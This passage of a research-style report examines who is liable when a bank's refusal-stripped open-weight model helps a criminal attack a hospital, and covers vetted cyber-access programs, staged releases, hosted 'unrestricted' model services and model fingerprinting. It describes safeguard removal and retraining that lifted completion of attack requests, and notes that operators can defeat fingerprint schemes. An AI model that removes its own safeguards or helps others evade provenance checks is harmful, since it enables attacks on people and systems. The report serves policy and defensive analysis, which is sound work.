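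The burden of not publishing the model is whatever the bank, outside researchers and anyone else would lose as a result. That burden would be small if the bank could send the model privately to the few researchers who need it.

Courts also look at what other professionals do. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* describes the English *Bolam* rule, under which a professional is not negligent if a responsible body of professional opinion accepts the practice. In the leak case, the bank could use its custody records to show that it met a recognized standard, such as the relevant RAND level, though the unencrypted laptop would count against it. In the publication case, it could point to the hundreds of modified models that people upload every month, but a habit common among mostly unidentified accounts is not responsible professional opinion.

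### Whether the bank's copy made a difference

The patient must then prove that the injury would probably not have happened without the bank's carelessness. This may be the hardest part of the claim, because thousands of other modified models already exist, as Casper and colleagues note. If there is a 90 percent chance that the criminal would have used one of those and done the same damage, the chance that the injury depended on the bank's copy is at most 10 percent, and the ordinary standard of proof requires more than 50 percent.

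A court might still resist this argument, because every publisher of a similar model could make it, and then no victim could recover from any of them. American courts sometimes relax the ordinary test for causation when two wrongdoers each did enough to cause the whole harm, as when two fires merge and burn down a house. The exception doesn't clearly apply here, since the other models played no part in the attack.

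The argument is much weaker if the bank's model had no close substitute, for example because it had valuable extra training. The patient would also need evidence that the criminal's model descended from the bank's copy and that the bank's changes contributed to the attack. The hobbyist's merge makes that contribution harder to prove, because the skill used in the attack might have come from the coding model.

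### The criminal's own decision

The bank could argue that the criminal's free choice broke the chain of causation. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* discusses a similar defense for the developer of a jailbroken model. The developer might have to show who jailbroke the model, that they defeated its safeguards, and perhaps that those safeguards were adequate. The bank can't easily use this defense, because it removed the safeguards itself. The original developer could use it, and might argue that the bank broke the chain.

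American law limits liability to harms that result from the risks that made the conduct wrongful. *Operational Agency* (2026) explains that a third party's act does not cut off liability when it falls within those risks. If publishing the model was careless because criminals might use it, a criminal's use of it falls within that risk. The same applies to a leak if the bank should have protected the weights from thieves. The argument that a criminal intervened is therefore a weaker defense than the argument that other models were available.

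### The EU's new product liability rules

Product liability can make a manufacturer pay even if it was careful. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) treats software, including AI systems, as a product, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud. The injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage. The published text covers products placed on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026. A correction changed that date to December 8, according to Lanphear, Speier and Vandenberghe (2026), three lawyers at Reed Smith.

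The new rules would cover the bank's model even if the original came out years earlier. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) explains that a substantial modification after the start date can bring an older product under the rules.

**Whether the bank is a manufacturer.** Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service, counts as a manufacturer. Unless product safety law sets its own threshold, a modification is substantial if it meets two conditions:

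- It changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee.
- It creates a new hazard, changes the nature of the hazard or increases the risk.

Safeguard removal seems to meet the second condition, however little computing it takes. The first is less certain. If the developer tested for safeguard removal before release, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, it foresaw the change, so the bank could argue that its modification was not substantial. However, the directive's introductory text describes a change in a product's "risk profile" as enough by itself.

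The directive treats a modification as within the original manufacturer's control if that manufacturer "authorises or consents to" it. If the developer released the original model under the permissive MIT license, the bank could argue that the developer consented and remains responsible. The developer could reply that general permission to modify the model is not consent to removing its safeguards. A license that forbids safeguard removal, such as Meta's, would help the developer. The bank might still count as a manufacturer if it put its own name on the model.

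**Whether the free software exemption applies.** The directive does not cover free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Uploading such software to an open repository doesn't remove the exemption unless the upload is commercial. A hobbyist or university laboratory would often qualify. The bank is less likely to, particularly if it released the model to attract customers or recruits, because supplying something free can still be commercial. Januschewsky, an Austrian consultant who builds his own software, also doubts in *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026) that a free tool on a company's website would be exempt, but says he is not certain.

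A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. The bank never marketed the leaked model, but its employees used it at work, and the directive defines "putting into service" to include a product's first use in a commercial activity. Under the directive's introductory text, manufacturers should not be liable when someone else takes a product out of the manufacturing process against their will. That fits a file stolen during training better than one stolen after months of use.

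**Whether the model is defective.** A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect. The bank would argue that its model, like a sharp knife, did what it was built to do. Courts must consider reasonably foreseeable use, but the directive's examples of foreseeable misuse involve an inattentive machine operator and a child, which are very different from ransomware. If a court did find a defect, the criminal's involvement would not reduce the bank's liability, and a warning on the download page would not be enough to make the model safe.

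*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) states that those who deploy modified models bear product liability under the directive. This claim seems too strong, given how many conditions the patient would have to satisfy.

After presenting a plausible claim, the patient could ask the court to order the bank to disclose relevant documents. If technical complexity made a defect or causal link excessively difficult to prove, the court would presume it once the patient had shown it was likely. The bank could still try to rebut the presumption by pointing to other available models.

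The hospital could not claim for its own losses, because the directive compensates only natural persons and excludes data used for professional purposes. In its discussion of companies that sell AI agents, ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) also says the new rules cover harm to people but not lost money.

### The state of national laws

One private party normally can't bring a claim against another under an EU directive until a country turns it into national law. The deadline is December 9, 2026. In September, Lanphear and colleagues found that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, 12 countries had drafts, and the other 12 had either published no draft or made no visible progress. Januschewsky reports that Germany passed its law on October 8 and published it on October 27. As of December 4, Austria's government had not yet submitted a bill to parliament, according to Januschewsky.

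The directive lets countries differ on a few points. Finland and Sweden have gone further and proposed dropping the word "excessive" from the test for easing the burden of proof. Lanphear and colleagues doubt that the directive allows this. If it does, the patient would have a somewhat better chance in those countries.

Each country's ordinary law still governs claims based on carelessness, because the EU withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) and Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, discuss the gaps this left. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that lawmakers are split over reviving such rules.

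### American product liability and California's AB 316

American courts have usually treated software as a service rather than a product, so *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) considers it unclear whether strict product liability, which does not require carelessness, will cover language models. Even if it does, strict liability normally applies to businesses that sell or distribute the product. A bank that gives away one model could argue that it is not in the business of supplying AI, and a bank whose model leaked would have a stronger argument.

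California's AB 316, which took effect on January 1, 2026, explicitly covers people who modify AI. It amended the state's Civil Code to bar anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from defending a lawsuit by claiming that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted."

AB 316 would barely affect the bank, because a human criminal directed the attack. The bank would rely on causation, foreseeability and the criminal's share of the fault, and AB 316 still allows all three arguments. The law would matter more if the model had been running as an agent and had attacked the hospital without instructions. The patient would still have to prove the rest of the claim. An analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee discusses the bill alongside the state's much older rule that people are responsible for injuries they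 cause through a lack of ordinary care.

### Hubs and redistributors

In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act prevents courts from treating a website as the publisher of information that someone else provided. Hugging Face would argue that model weights are information from its users, so it is not liable for hosting them. That argument seems strong when Hugging Face only stores the weights, but no court is known to have applied Section 230 to model weights. The argument would be weaker if Hugging Face ran the model for a criminal making ransomware, because its own service would then have helped produce the ransomware. Section 230 does not block federal criminal charges.

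Section 230 also protects users who pass on other people's information, so the redistributor might have a defense if it re-uploaded the model unchanged. The defense is less certain if it compressed the model, because compression produces a new file, even though the redistributor added no harmful ability. Section 230 would not protect the bank, since the modification is its own work.

The EU's Digital Services Act protects a host from liability for illegal content it doesn't know about, provided it acts promptly once it finds out. The Act does not require hosts to monitor everything they store. A modified model is not illegal merely because it lacks refusals, so a complaint about the published version might give Hugging Face no legal reason to act. In the leak case, the bank could report that the file was stolen and contains trade secrets. If Hugging Face ignored a well-documented report,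 it could lose its protection.

The product liability directive adds little liability for a hub that only hosts files. An online platform can be liable like a distributor if it lets consumers buy from traders, presents the product as if the platform or someone under its control supplied it, and fails to identify a responsible business within a month of a request. A free download page with the uploader's name at the top probably doesn't meet those conditions.

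### Criminal law on supplying tools

Britain's Computer Misuse Act makes it a crime to make, adapt or supply a program intending that someone use it for a computer crime, or to supply one believing that someone is likely to use it that way. Carelessness alone would therefore not make the bank guilty of supplying a hacking tool. In the leak, the bank did not supply the model to anyone outside its own work. In the publication, prosecutors would have to prove that the bank had the required intention or belief.

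That second offense creates some risk for any publisher. If thousands of people download a modified model, the bank may well believe that at least one of them is a criminal. But a tool with many lawful uses is a poor basis for a prosecution, and under their guidance, British prosecutors consider whether people widely use it for legitimate purposes.

EU law requires member countries to criminalize intentionally supplying a program designed or adapted primarily for attacking computers, if the supplier intends someone to use it in an attack. The Budapest Convention, an international treaty on cybercrime, has a similar rule and expressly protects authorized security testing. The bank could show that it made the model for such testing. An account that advertises a model by boasting about the ransomware the model wrote would find that much harder to show.

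Under American law, a person who helps with someone else's crime is generally liable only if they intended to help it succeed. Just Security notes that it remains uncertain how prosecutors and courts will apply such rules to generative AI. A redistributor is at little risk if its software compresses models automatically and nobody there knows that a user is planning a crime. The risk would be greater if a customer had sent it a message describing a planned attack.

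### Whether modifiers should pay

The first argument for holding the bank responsible is that it controlled the relevant decisions. dri.es' *Responsibility follows control* argues that model developers should answer for training and release, product builders for permissions and deployment, and users for deliberate misuse. The bank removed the refusals, chose who could hold the file and, in the publication case, released it. It could have prevented the harm more cheaply than the hospital could. Making it pay would also compensate a patient who might otherwise get nothing.

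Publishing the model for free is not a good reason to excuse the bank from liability. In *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI*, Choi traces the idea of special treatment for open-source developers to charitable immunity, a discredited theory that protected charities from lawsuits. A charity that carelessly injures someone normally has to pay damages, and Choi sees no reason to treat donated code differently.

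*Fault-Based Liability for Artificial Intelligence Torts* (Wu, 2026) proposes exempting non-commercial, fully open-source AI systems, though it acknowledges that openness may increase misuse. The exemption would protect a university laboratory that publishes a modified model so others can check its experiments. The laboratory may be unable to afford insurance, and even a lawsuit it would win could cost more than the project. But the exemption would also protect a careless hobbyist, and a patient's injury is the same whoever made the model.

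Negligence can already take research into account. Ramakrishnan favors it partly because it weighs the benefits a risky activity brings to other people. A laboratory could point to what others learned from its model, while a bank that published one for attention would have fewer benefits to cite. The disadvantage is that neither would know the result until a court had weighed the evidence.

Clearer rules could reduce that uncertainty. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) suggests that governments could clarify how negligence and similar rules apply to people who modify models, or issue voluntary guidance. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes protecting developers from lawsuits over users' misuse if they take part in a private oversight scheme. A weaker version would presume that those developers had acted properly unless victims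 proved otherwise. If that version also covered people who modify models, it would reward a laboratory for looking after its weights while still letting the patient bring a claim.

Like a license ban, liability would mostly restrain identifiable companies such as the bank, and *The Open-Weight Paradox* observes that it does little about non-commercial misuse. This is a good reason not to expect liability to stop the models from spreading, but a weaker reason not to compensate the patient when the harm would not have happened without the bank's model.

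### Facts that would change the outcome

| Party | What would increase its exposure | What would reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Bank, after a leak | It knew about the unprotected copy and did nothing | Records of good security and a prompt report to the hub |
| Bank, after publication | It advertised the model for attacks or trained it to carry them out | Equally capable modified models were already easy to get |
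| Original developer | It had consented to this kind of modification | Its safeguards worked until the bank removed them |
| Redistributor | It knew that a particular user was planning a crime | It made an automatic copy without payment |
| Hub | It ran the model itself or ignored a detailed report of a stolen file | It only stored the file and acted quickly on reports |

Evidence on the criminal's computer could settle much of the patient's case against the bank. If it showed that several other models had failed to produce working ransomware before one derived from the bank's model succeeded, the bank could no longer argue that any modified model would have worked. If it showed that the criminal had a dozen models capable of producing the ransomware, the claim would probably fail even if the bank had been careless.

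## Vetted access and norms on publication

If the bank had tested its network with a model that someone else hosted, the contractor would have had no model file to lose. Anthropic and OpenAI now offer this kind of access to vetted users. An organization that makes its own modified model can also limit who gets it, delay its release, or publish its findings without releasing the model.

### Anthropic's program

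Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes how the company gave Claude Mythos Preview to 11 partners in April 2026, including Apple, Google and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain important software. Anthropic wanted them to find and fix flaws before attackers had a comparable model. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organizations spent the next two months lobbying for access, and that Anthropic expanded it to more than 200 companies and governments in early June.

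That month Anthropic released a newer model under two names. The public version, Fable 5, passes requests about hacking to an older model. Mythos 5 is the same model without some of the safeguards, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Only vetted organizations could use Mythos 5.

Since October 6, security teams have applied through a program with three levels, which covers Mythos 5.1 and later versions. The original partners are moving to the highest level. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out the terms:

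| Level | Work it unlocks | Who can apply | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking reported flaws | Individuals and organizations | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorized penetration testing, writing exploits | Organizations | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorized attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organizations | 25 | None |

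A penetration-testing firm can qualify for Red Team Access if it has a recognized accreditation or has recently been publicly credited with finding a flaw. A smaller firm without either can qualify if it has been registered for a year, employs two certified testers and has evidence of recent work. Every firm at this level must also confirm that it runs background checks and controls the devices its staff use. For Specialized Access, Anthropic reviews each applicant with the US government and asks what the applicant cannot do at the level below.

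Anthropic normally requires data retention so it can look for misuse. Some organizations have an exemption, and the company plans to let others keep the data in cloud storage they control. Until then, a testing firm may have to explain to a client why Anthropic will have details of the client's network. The firm also needs separate approval to work for clients. Under the usual arrangement, the firm's staff use the model and review the finished work before the client sees it, and the client sees nothing else.

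Even a two-day wait is too long in the middle of an attack, so Hugging Face's investigators would have had to join beforehand. The program would not help a filter maker who needs examples of threats, because it relaxes only the safeguards on hacking. It also bans denial-of-service attacks, which overload a system until it stops responding, although some clients pay testers to attempt them.

### OpenAI's program

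OpenAI's program, Daybreak, has two levels. Daybreak Blue removes the filters that OpenAI places around some of its general models, and Daybreak Red adds models trained for security work. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (OpenAI, 2026) reports a test that helps explain why the company built the second level. GPT-5.6 Sol, a general model, carried out 1.5 percent of requests for advanced attack techniques with the filters and 2.0 percent without them, so nearly all the refusals came from the model's training.

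OpenAI therefore retrained it, and the resulting model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, completed 95.0 percent of the same requests. OpenAI had done to its own model roughly what other companies do to open-weight ones, but it kept the weights private. Daybreak Blue can still be useful despite its low score, since OpenAI intends that level for work such as incident response and malware analysis. The retrained model did worse than the general model on a test of finding flaws and writing them up, which OpenAI attributes partly to shorter reports.

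By late November 2026, individuals could apply only for Daybreak Blue, according to OpenAI. Organizations could apply for Daybreak Red, but needed further approval for the newer GPT-6 Cyber. Daybreak Blue does not change how often OpenAI's latest general model, GPT-6.2 Astra, refuses, so an individual researcher who wants fewer refusals has to use an older model.

OpenAI checks identities, monitors use and makes customers sign legal statements about what they will do. Since September it has also required individual members to log in with a hardware security key. Customers may not resell their access or build it into products for other people, and approval doesn't exempt them from data retention.

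These programs can still admit the wrong person. A tester with a genuine certificate might attack a company that never agreed to a test, and neither provider can easily check every target. A provider that notices can close the account, but this power also worries honest customers. Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies, so a firm that builds its business on the program could lose its main tool over a misunderstanding.

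### Giving customers results

Many defenders need only a model's findings, not direct access to the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that access is riskiest when users can prompt the model directly, because a malicious user can try to steer it. In August the company began running Mythos 5 inside a product that scans a customer's code and returns a list of flaws with suggested fixes, but does not let the customer ask the model to write an exploit.

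This suits a hospital that wants to repair its software but has no security researchers. It is less useful to a penetration tester, who has to try things the product's designers did not plan for. The results themselves could also help an attacker if they list unfixed flaws in a widely used open-source program, so the provider still has to care whose code it is scanning.

### Z.ai's delayed release

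Z.ai restricted its model only temporarily. When it announced GLM-5.3 on August 14, 2026, it said it would withhold the weights for about two weeks while it tested the model and strengthened its safeguards. Reuters journalists Baptista and Chen reported that selected partners would get access first. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told them that, to his knowledge, no Chinese laboratory had publicly cited safety as a reason for delaying weights before. American developers had done so years earlier. In 2019, OpenAI released GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months, starting with the smallest.

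Z.ai published the weights on August 25, after 11 days. By September 2, people had downloaded the two versions about 536,000 times from their original pages, according to figures collected by noze.

Z.ai had also promised to reserve the most sensitive hacking functions for verified users. It could enforce that rule on its own service. But it acknowledged that it could not control how people modified or used the published weights, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. The startup that soon removed GLM-5.3's refusals did not have to run Z.ai's checks on its customers.

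A delay can still help if partners use the time to fix flaws that the model would otherwise help attackers find. Z.ai says its GLM models have found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them serious. Developers could not realistically fix that many and get everyone to install the fixes in 11 days. Defenders had Mythos Preview for more than four months before GLM-5.3's weights came out, which is a much more useful head start.

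Not every open-weight model needs such a delay. In July, American and British government institutes tested Kimi K3 on 41 tasks that involved attacking software. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that it never achieved the most serious outcome, running arbitrary code on the target. The most capable proprietary models, tested without safeguards, did so on an average of 20 tasks. A developer could run tests like these first and base the length of the delay on the results.

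A security company could also delay publishing a modified model. During the delay, its partners might discover that the model repeats details of a client's network, or that it is much better at attacks than the company thought. The company could then cancel the release. If it does publish the model, the delay will do little to limit copying afterward.

### Selling access to a modified model

Abliteration, a Palo Alto startup named after the weight-editing method, modified GLM-5.3. It runs the model itself and does not offer the weights for download, according to Fame Systems' *Startup Strips Refusal Behavior From AI Models and Profits From It* (2026). Its customers therefore cannot upload the weights to a hub, though they could train another model on the modified model's answers.

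In *LLMs for Security Teams*, a page copied in May 2026, Abliteration told customers to get explicit written authorization before testing any system and said that it investigated abuse and could suspend accounts. For an extra fee, it offers software that refuses or rewrites requests according to rules the customer writes. A bank can use this software to restrict its employees, but a criminal has no reason to buy it. Abliteration's own limits cover self-harm and sexual content involving children, but not hacking.

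The company Abliteration doesn't require standard identity checks. It considers them a poor way to tell legitimate use from abuse and warns that barriers to access could shut out smaller providers. The company is right that checking a passport can't establish what its owner intends, but an identity check makes it harder to open a new account after a suspension and gives the police a name to start with.

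For ordinary use, the company also stores only operational data, not requests or answers. A penetration tester with a client's secrets to protect would welcome this. But if somebody used the service to write ransomware, investigators might find out when the account was active and still not know what the user had asked for. Anthropic's program protects testers less but leaves investigators more evidence. Storing requests in encrypted form for a limited period, and opening them only after a specific complaint, might satisfy both testers and investigators.

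The company's co-founder, who goes by Devon, says the service lets defenders "move as fast as possible" by imitating attackers. SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models* reports that some security firms value such tools, while others prefer to retrain existing models. Andrew Yoon, an AI safety expert, compares models without refusals to "sociopaths" and expects people to use them for harm. Chris McGuire objects to the lack of regulation. Gizmodo's *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* also quotes investor Ejaaz Amahadeen, who calls the launch a "nightmare scenario" and predicts a gray market of companies selling similar services.

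In October, Abliteration launched a cheaper version of its "unrestricted AI" while developers were rushing to repair two serious flaws in PHP, the programming language behind about seven in ten websites (Wright, 2026, *Abliteration Launches Cheaper Version of Its 'Unrestricted AI'*). The timing is not evidence that anyone used the service to attack those websites.

Keeping the weights in-house has some value because it prevents one more copy from spreading, but it has little effect on the overall supply, since other modified versions of GLM-5.3 are available for download. Hosting may also bring in new users, because few people own a computer that can run the model. Whether a hosted service is safer than a published file therefore depends mostly on how carefully the operator vets customers and responds to abuse. Abliteration does much less vetting than Anthropic or OpenAI.

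### Norms for organizations that modify models

There seems to be no published standard for when a lawful organization may remove a model's refusals or who should have access to the modified model. The closest guidance covers risky models in general. NeurIPS, one of the largest AI research conferences, asks authors to describe their safeguards when they release a model with a high risk of misuse. In 2023 Partnership on AI, a nonprofit of developers and researchers, advised companies with the most advanced models to start with staged or restricted access. *Guardrails Under Test* calls for testing how well safeguards resist removal before a developer publishes a model's weights. None of this guidance covers what a security company should do with a model after removing its refusals, but existing practice suggests some reasonable rules.

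Before modifying a model, the organization could describe the work, list the unmodified models it tried, and explain why vetted access would not meet its needs. Anthropic already asks Specialized Access applicants a similar question. A short document would be enough if someone outside the project had to approve it. It should also name the people who will hold the weights and say when the weights will be deleted. Some teams would discover while writing it that another open-weight model does the job without changes.

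OpenAI published findings on its harmful versions of gpt-oss but never released the weights. Its August 2025 paper described the training in general terms, mentioning that the models used a web browser for biology and worked through practice challenges for hacking. The paper also compared the results with those of other models. The retrained versions scored below o3, a closed model that OpenAI already offered.

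Readers could learn roughly how dangerous the model might become without getting the dangerous version. But they had to take OpenAI's scores largely on trust, and the company had a commercial interest in concluding that the release was safe. It asked outside experts to review its methods, which helps. Letting a government institute test the retrained versions on OpenAI's own machines would have been a stronger check, without the weights leaving the company.

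Withholding weights does not stop a method from spreading, however, as the spread of abliteration after Arditi's research showed. A laboratory that discovers a much easier way to remove safeguards should therefore consider what its paper explains as well as which files it uploads. It could warn the affected developers before publishing, as security researchers do with software flaws. A warning would help less than it does with software, because a developer can fix the next model but not the copies people already have.

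**Sharing on request.** A second team that needs the exact file could ask for it by name and explain the experiment. The first team could then send it under a written agreement that bans redistribution, sets a security standard and gives a deletion date. This is stricter than a gated repository that approves everyone automatically, but a recipient can still leak the file, as an employee of a Mistral customer did with one of Mistral's models. If the second team only needs to run tests, it could do so on the first team's machines without receiving a copy.

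The first team could unfairly refuse a request from a researcher at a little-known university or from a critic of its work. It could publish its criteria in advance and let somebody else hear appeals. A small laboratory may not have time for this, so a university or a professional association might be better placed to handle requests for several laboratories.

An organization that publishes or shares a modified model should name the original model, say that it removed refusals, describe what it tested, list any refusals that remain, and give a contact for reporting problems. A developer building a homework helper needs this information because the model's ordinary answers may not reveal that it will also help with a request about explosives.

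Disclosing that a model's safeguards were removed also makes the model easier to find for people who might misuse it. The organization can reduce that problem by stating the change in the model's description and leaving words such as "unrestricted" out of its name, since those words mostly attract people who search for them. The description is enough to inform a careful developer.

### The Cobalt Strike precedent

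Security companies have faced a similar problem with Cobalt Strike, a program that security testers use to imitate an intruder who has already entered a network. The tester places a small piece of software on each compromised computer that receives commands from a control server. Fortra, the American company that sells the program, vets customers before they can buy it, but criminals pirated it anyway. Microsoft linked the types of ransomware spread using pirated copies to more than 68 attacks on healthcare organizations in over 19 countries.

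On March 31, 2023, a federal court in New York allowed Microsoft, Fortra and Health-ISAC, a healthcare security group, to disrupt servers running pirated copies of Fortra's Cobalt Strike software. Their case rested partly on copyright. Police later joined the effort. During one week in June 2024, police led by Britain's National Crime Agency reported 690 internet addresses to service providers in 27 countries, and the providers took down 593 of them. In March 2025, Fortra reported that the number of unauthorized copies seen in use had fallen by 80 percent over two years.

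The figure comes from the company that sells the program and covers only the copies it could observe. It is also weak evidence of how many attacks took place. Microsoft had reported in 2022 that some attackers were switching to Sliver, a free, open-source program that does much the same job. Still, after vetting failed to keep the program from criminals, years of enforcement seem to have made pirated copies much less common. An organization that loses control of a modified model may likewise still be able to limit its spread.

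But enforcement would be much harder against modified models. A Cobalt Strike control server has to communicate with the computers it controls, so investigators who scan the internet can often recognize one. A model can write malware on an offline laptop. Z.ai also gave everyone permission to copy and alter GLM-5.3, while Fortra never let strangers copy Cobalt Strike. And although security software eventually recognizes an old pirated copy of Cobalt Strike, an old model can keep writing new code.

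The precedent fits criminal chatbots better, because they too depend on servers that investigators can look for.

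## Tracing copies and making models harder to modify

An investigator who finds a criminal chatbot's server may not know which model runs on it or where that model came from. To help identify the model, the investigator can use a fingerprint, which is a property of a model's weights or answers that lets someone recognize its copies and descendants. Developers can also try to make a model's safeguards harder to remove, but researchers have had much less success with that than with fingerprinting.

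### Placed and found fingerprints

*Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (Nasery, Contente and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes fingerprints that a developer places in a model from those that a tester finds in it. To place one, the developer trains the model to give an unusual answer to a secret question. If a suspect chatbot gives the same answer, it probably runs a copy of that model. The developer has to add the fingerprint before anyone else gets a copy.

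A found fingerprint uses features the model already has, such as patterns in its weights or its choice of words, so it also works for models that are already public.

A good fingerprint has to identify copies without flagging unrelated models, survive ordinary changes to the model and leave the model's abilities intact. The person running a suspected copy also shouldn't be able to recognize the test. These aims can conflict. For example, a very strange question is unlikely to produce the secret answer from an unrelated model, but it is easy to notice.

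Such tests have settled at least one dispute. In 2024, the makers of Llama3-V withdrew the model after outsiders used its answers to show that it came from another team's model, which the makers had not credited.

### How a test decides that one model descends from another

Hugging Face lets uploaders name the model they started from, but this is optional and the site doesn't verify it. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) puts the number of models on the site at 2.9 million in July 2026 and cites earlier research that found over 60 percent name no parent model.

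A tester who can only ask a model questions can compare its answers with those of a suspected parent. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test that gives both models the same random prompts and counts how often they produce the same next word. Unrelated models can also agree often because they learn from similar text, so the tester compares the suspicious model with several control models known not to be its parents. If the suspicious model agrees with the suspected parent on 620 of 1,000 prompts but with the closest control on only 410, the difference is too large to be chance, and the tester concludes that the model descends from the suspected parent.

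When run on more than 600 models, this test found 80 to 90 percent of the true descendants, and 90 to 95 percent of the matches it reported were correct. The largest of those models had 4 billion weights, about half as many as a typical modified model.

A tester who has the file can compare the weights directly. Retraining usually changes each weight only slightly, so a descendant's weights still follow its parent's pattern. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool compares weights from the same positions in each model, reading 100 to 300 megabytes of a 15-gigabyte file. One of its four measurements is cosine similarity, which is close to 1 when two sets of weights follow the same pattern and close to 0 when they are unrelated. A four-bit copy of a Mistral model scored 0.998 against its original and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape.

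The tool reports a match only if it calculates that the probability of one is at least 90 percent. In a test on 15 real models, it identified the right parent for all 13 whose parent was included in the comparison, and it made no false matches in 107 other comparisons. These results are encouraging but not conclusive, because a tool with a false-match rate of almost 3 percent would have about a 1 in 20 chance of making no false matches in 107 comparisons.

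Some methods make many more false matches. Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, compared six methods on 56 models from seven families, using a similarity of 0.5 as the threshold for a match:

| Method | What it compares | Related pairs matched | Unrelated pairs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCS | Weights | 91.7% | 100% |
| ICS | Weights | 93.9% | 100% |
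| REEF | Internal activity | 100% | 0% |
| CREF | Internal activity | 100% | 2.1% |
| AttnDiff | Internal activity | 100% | 28.6% |
| TrFP | How internal activity changes from layer to layer | 100% | 100% |

REEF wrongly matched every pair of unrelated models. Models trained separately on similar text seem to develop similar internal activity, so similarity alone is poor evidence that one model was derived from another. A stricter threshold would help some of these methods. AttnDiff, for example, gave related pairs an average score of 0.99 and unrelated pairs 0.75. TrFP performed best, but it is Tang and colleagues' own method, so it needs an independent test.

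Models trained on the same data can also look as if one descends from the other. *TokenPrint* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) compared models trained separately on identical data with retrained models and their parents, using only three pairs of each kind. The separately trained models had more similar answers (0.48) than the retrained models and their parents (0.39). The method was good at finding a model's close relatives but often could not identify the parent. For five models with known parents, it ranked the parent in the top two candidates every time, but first only once.

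*Training Leaves Traces* (2026) describes a weight-based test that detects shared ancestry between models but cannot establish which came from the other or who owns them. That information would have to come from upload dates and training records. A match also isn't evidence of wrongdoing, since many licenses allow anyone to build on a model.

### Whether fingerprints survive changes

The survey *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025) lists further training, quantization, pruning (removing parts of a model) and merging as the changes that a fingerprint should survive. Distillation is even harder for a fingerprint to survive, because a model trained only on another model's answers need not contain any of that model's weights.

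Quantization does the least damage to fingerprints. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (Xu and Sheng, 2026) used the internal pattern that a model produces when it refuses a request, and quantized copies scored between 0.97 and 0.99 against their originals. In *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026), fingerprints deliberately added to models also survived quantization.

Fingerprints usually survive **further training** too. Most models in *Prompt2Fingerprint* kept their placed fingerprints after more training on unrelated data. In *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested a found fingerprint on about 700 retrained or quantized versions of five models and reported high detection rates with almost no false matches. According to Tang and colleagues, very heavy retraining can weaken methods that compare weights.

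Merging weakens a fingerprint without necessarily hiding it. Merged models scored between 0.67 and 0.79 in Xu and Sheng's tests, which still identified the right family for all 76 derived models, including the merges. Bin Adil and Aamir can also estimate the proportions of each parent model in a merge. A merge might combine about 70 percent of one parent's weight with 30 percent of another's at every position, so their tool searches for the proportions that best fit the merged weights. For one merge with a published recipe, its estimates were within 0.011 of the true proportions.

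In the bank and hospital example, this could show that the criminal's model contained the bank's weights, but not that those weights had contributed to the attack.

Tests that compare weights can't detect distillation, in which one model is trained on another's answers. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (2026) instead proposes that the developer slightly adjust the original model's word choices, so that a model trained on its answers picks up a detectable bias. This suits a company that sells access to a model it runs itself, but someone with a downloaded copy could run it without the adjustment.

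Xu and Sheng's fingerprint depends on refusals, so safeguard removal is a particular problem for it. Two models with broken safeguards scored only about 0.5 against their originals, though unrelated models scored below 0.1. Two models are too few to show how well the method works on modified models in general.

These results mostly concern people who were not trying to hide anything. Nasery and colleagues found that a determined operator could defeat all ten schemes they examined, most of them nearly every time, while keeping the model useful. So although a match can be good evidence that one model descends from another, the lack of a match is weak evidence that they are unrelated.

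### A different mark for each recipient

An organization that shares a modified model could place a different fingerprint in each recipient's copy. If a copy appeared on a hub, the organization could test it for each fingerprint and find out whose copy had leaked. The watermark in the leaked Mistral model may have served a similar purpose.

The chance of a false match grows with the number of recipients. Suppose a company gives differently marked copies to 40 testers, and each mark has a 1 percent chance of being detected in a file that doesn't contain it. If a file came from somewhere else, the chance that it matches at least one tester's mark is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or about 33 percent. To bring that below 1 percent, the company would need marks with a false-match rate of about 0.025 percent each.

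A correct match identifies which copy leaked but doesn't prove who leaked it. A thief may have taken the file from the tester's laptop. The company would need its access logs to find out what happened, but it would know which laptop to investigate.

### Signed files and lineage records

A publisher can compute a model file's hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and sign it with a secret key. Anyone who downloads the file can recompute the hash and check it against the signature to see whether the file is exactly what the publisher released.

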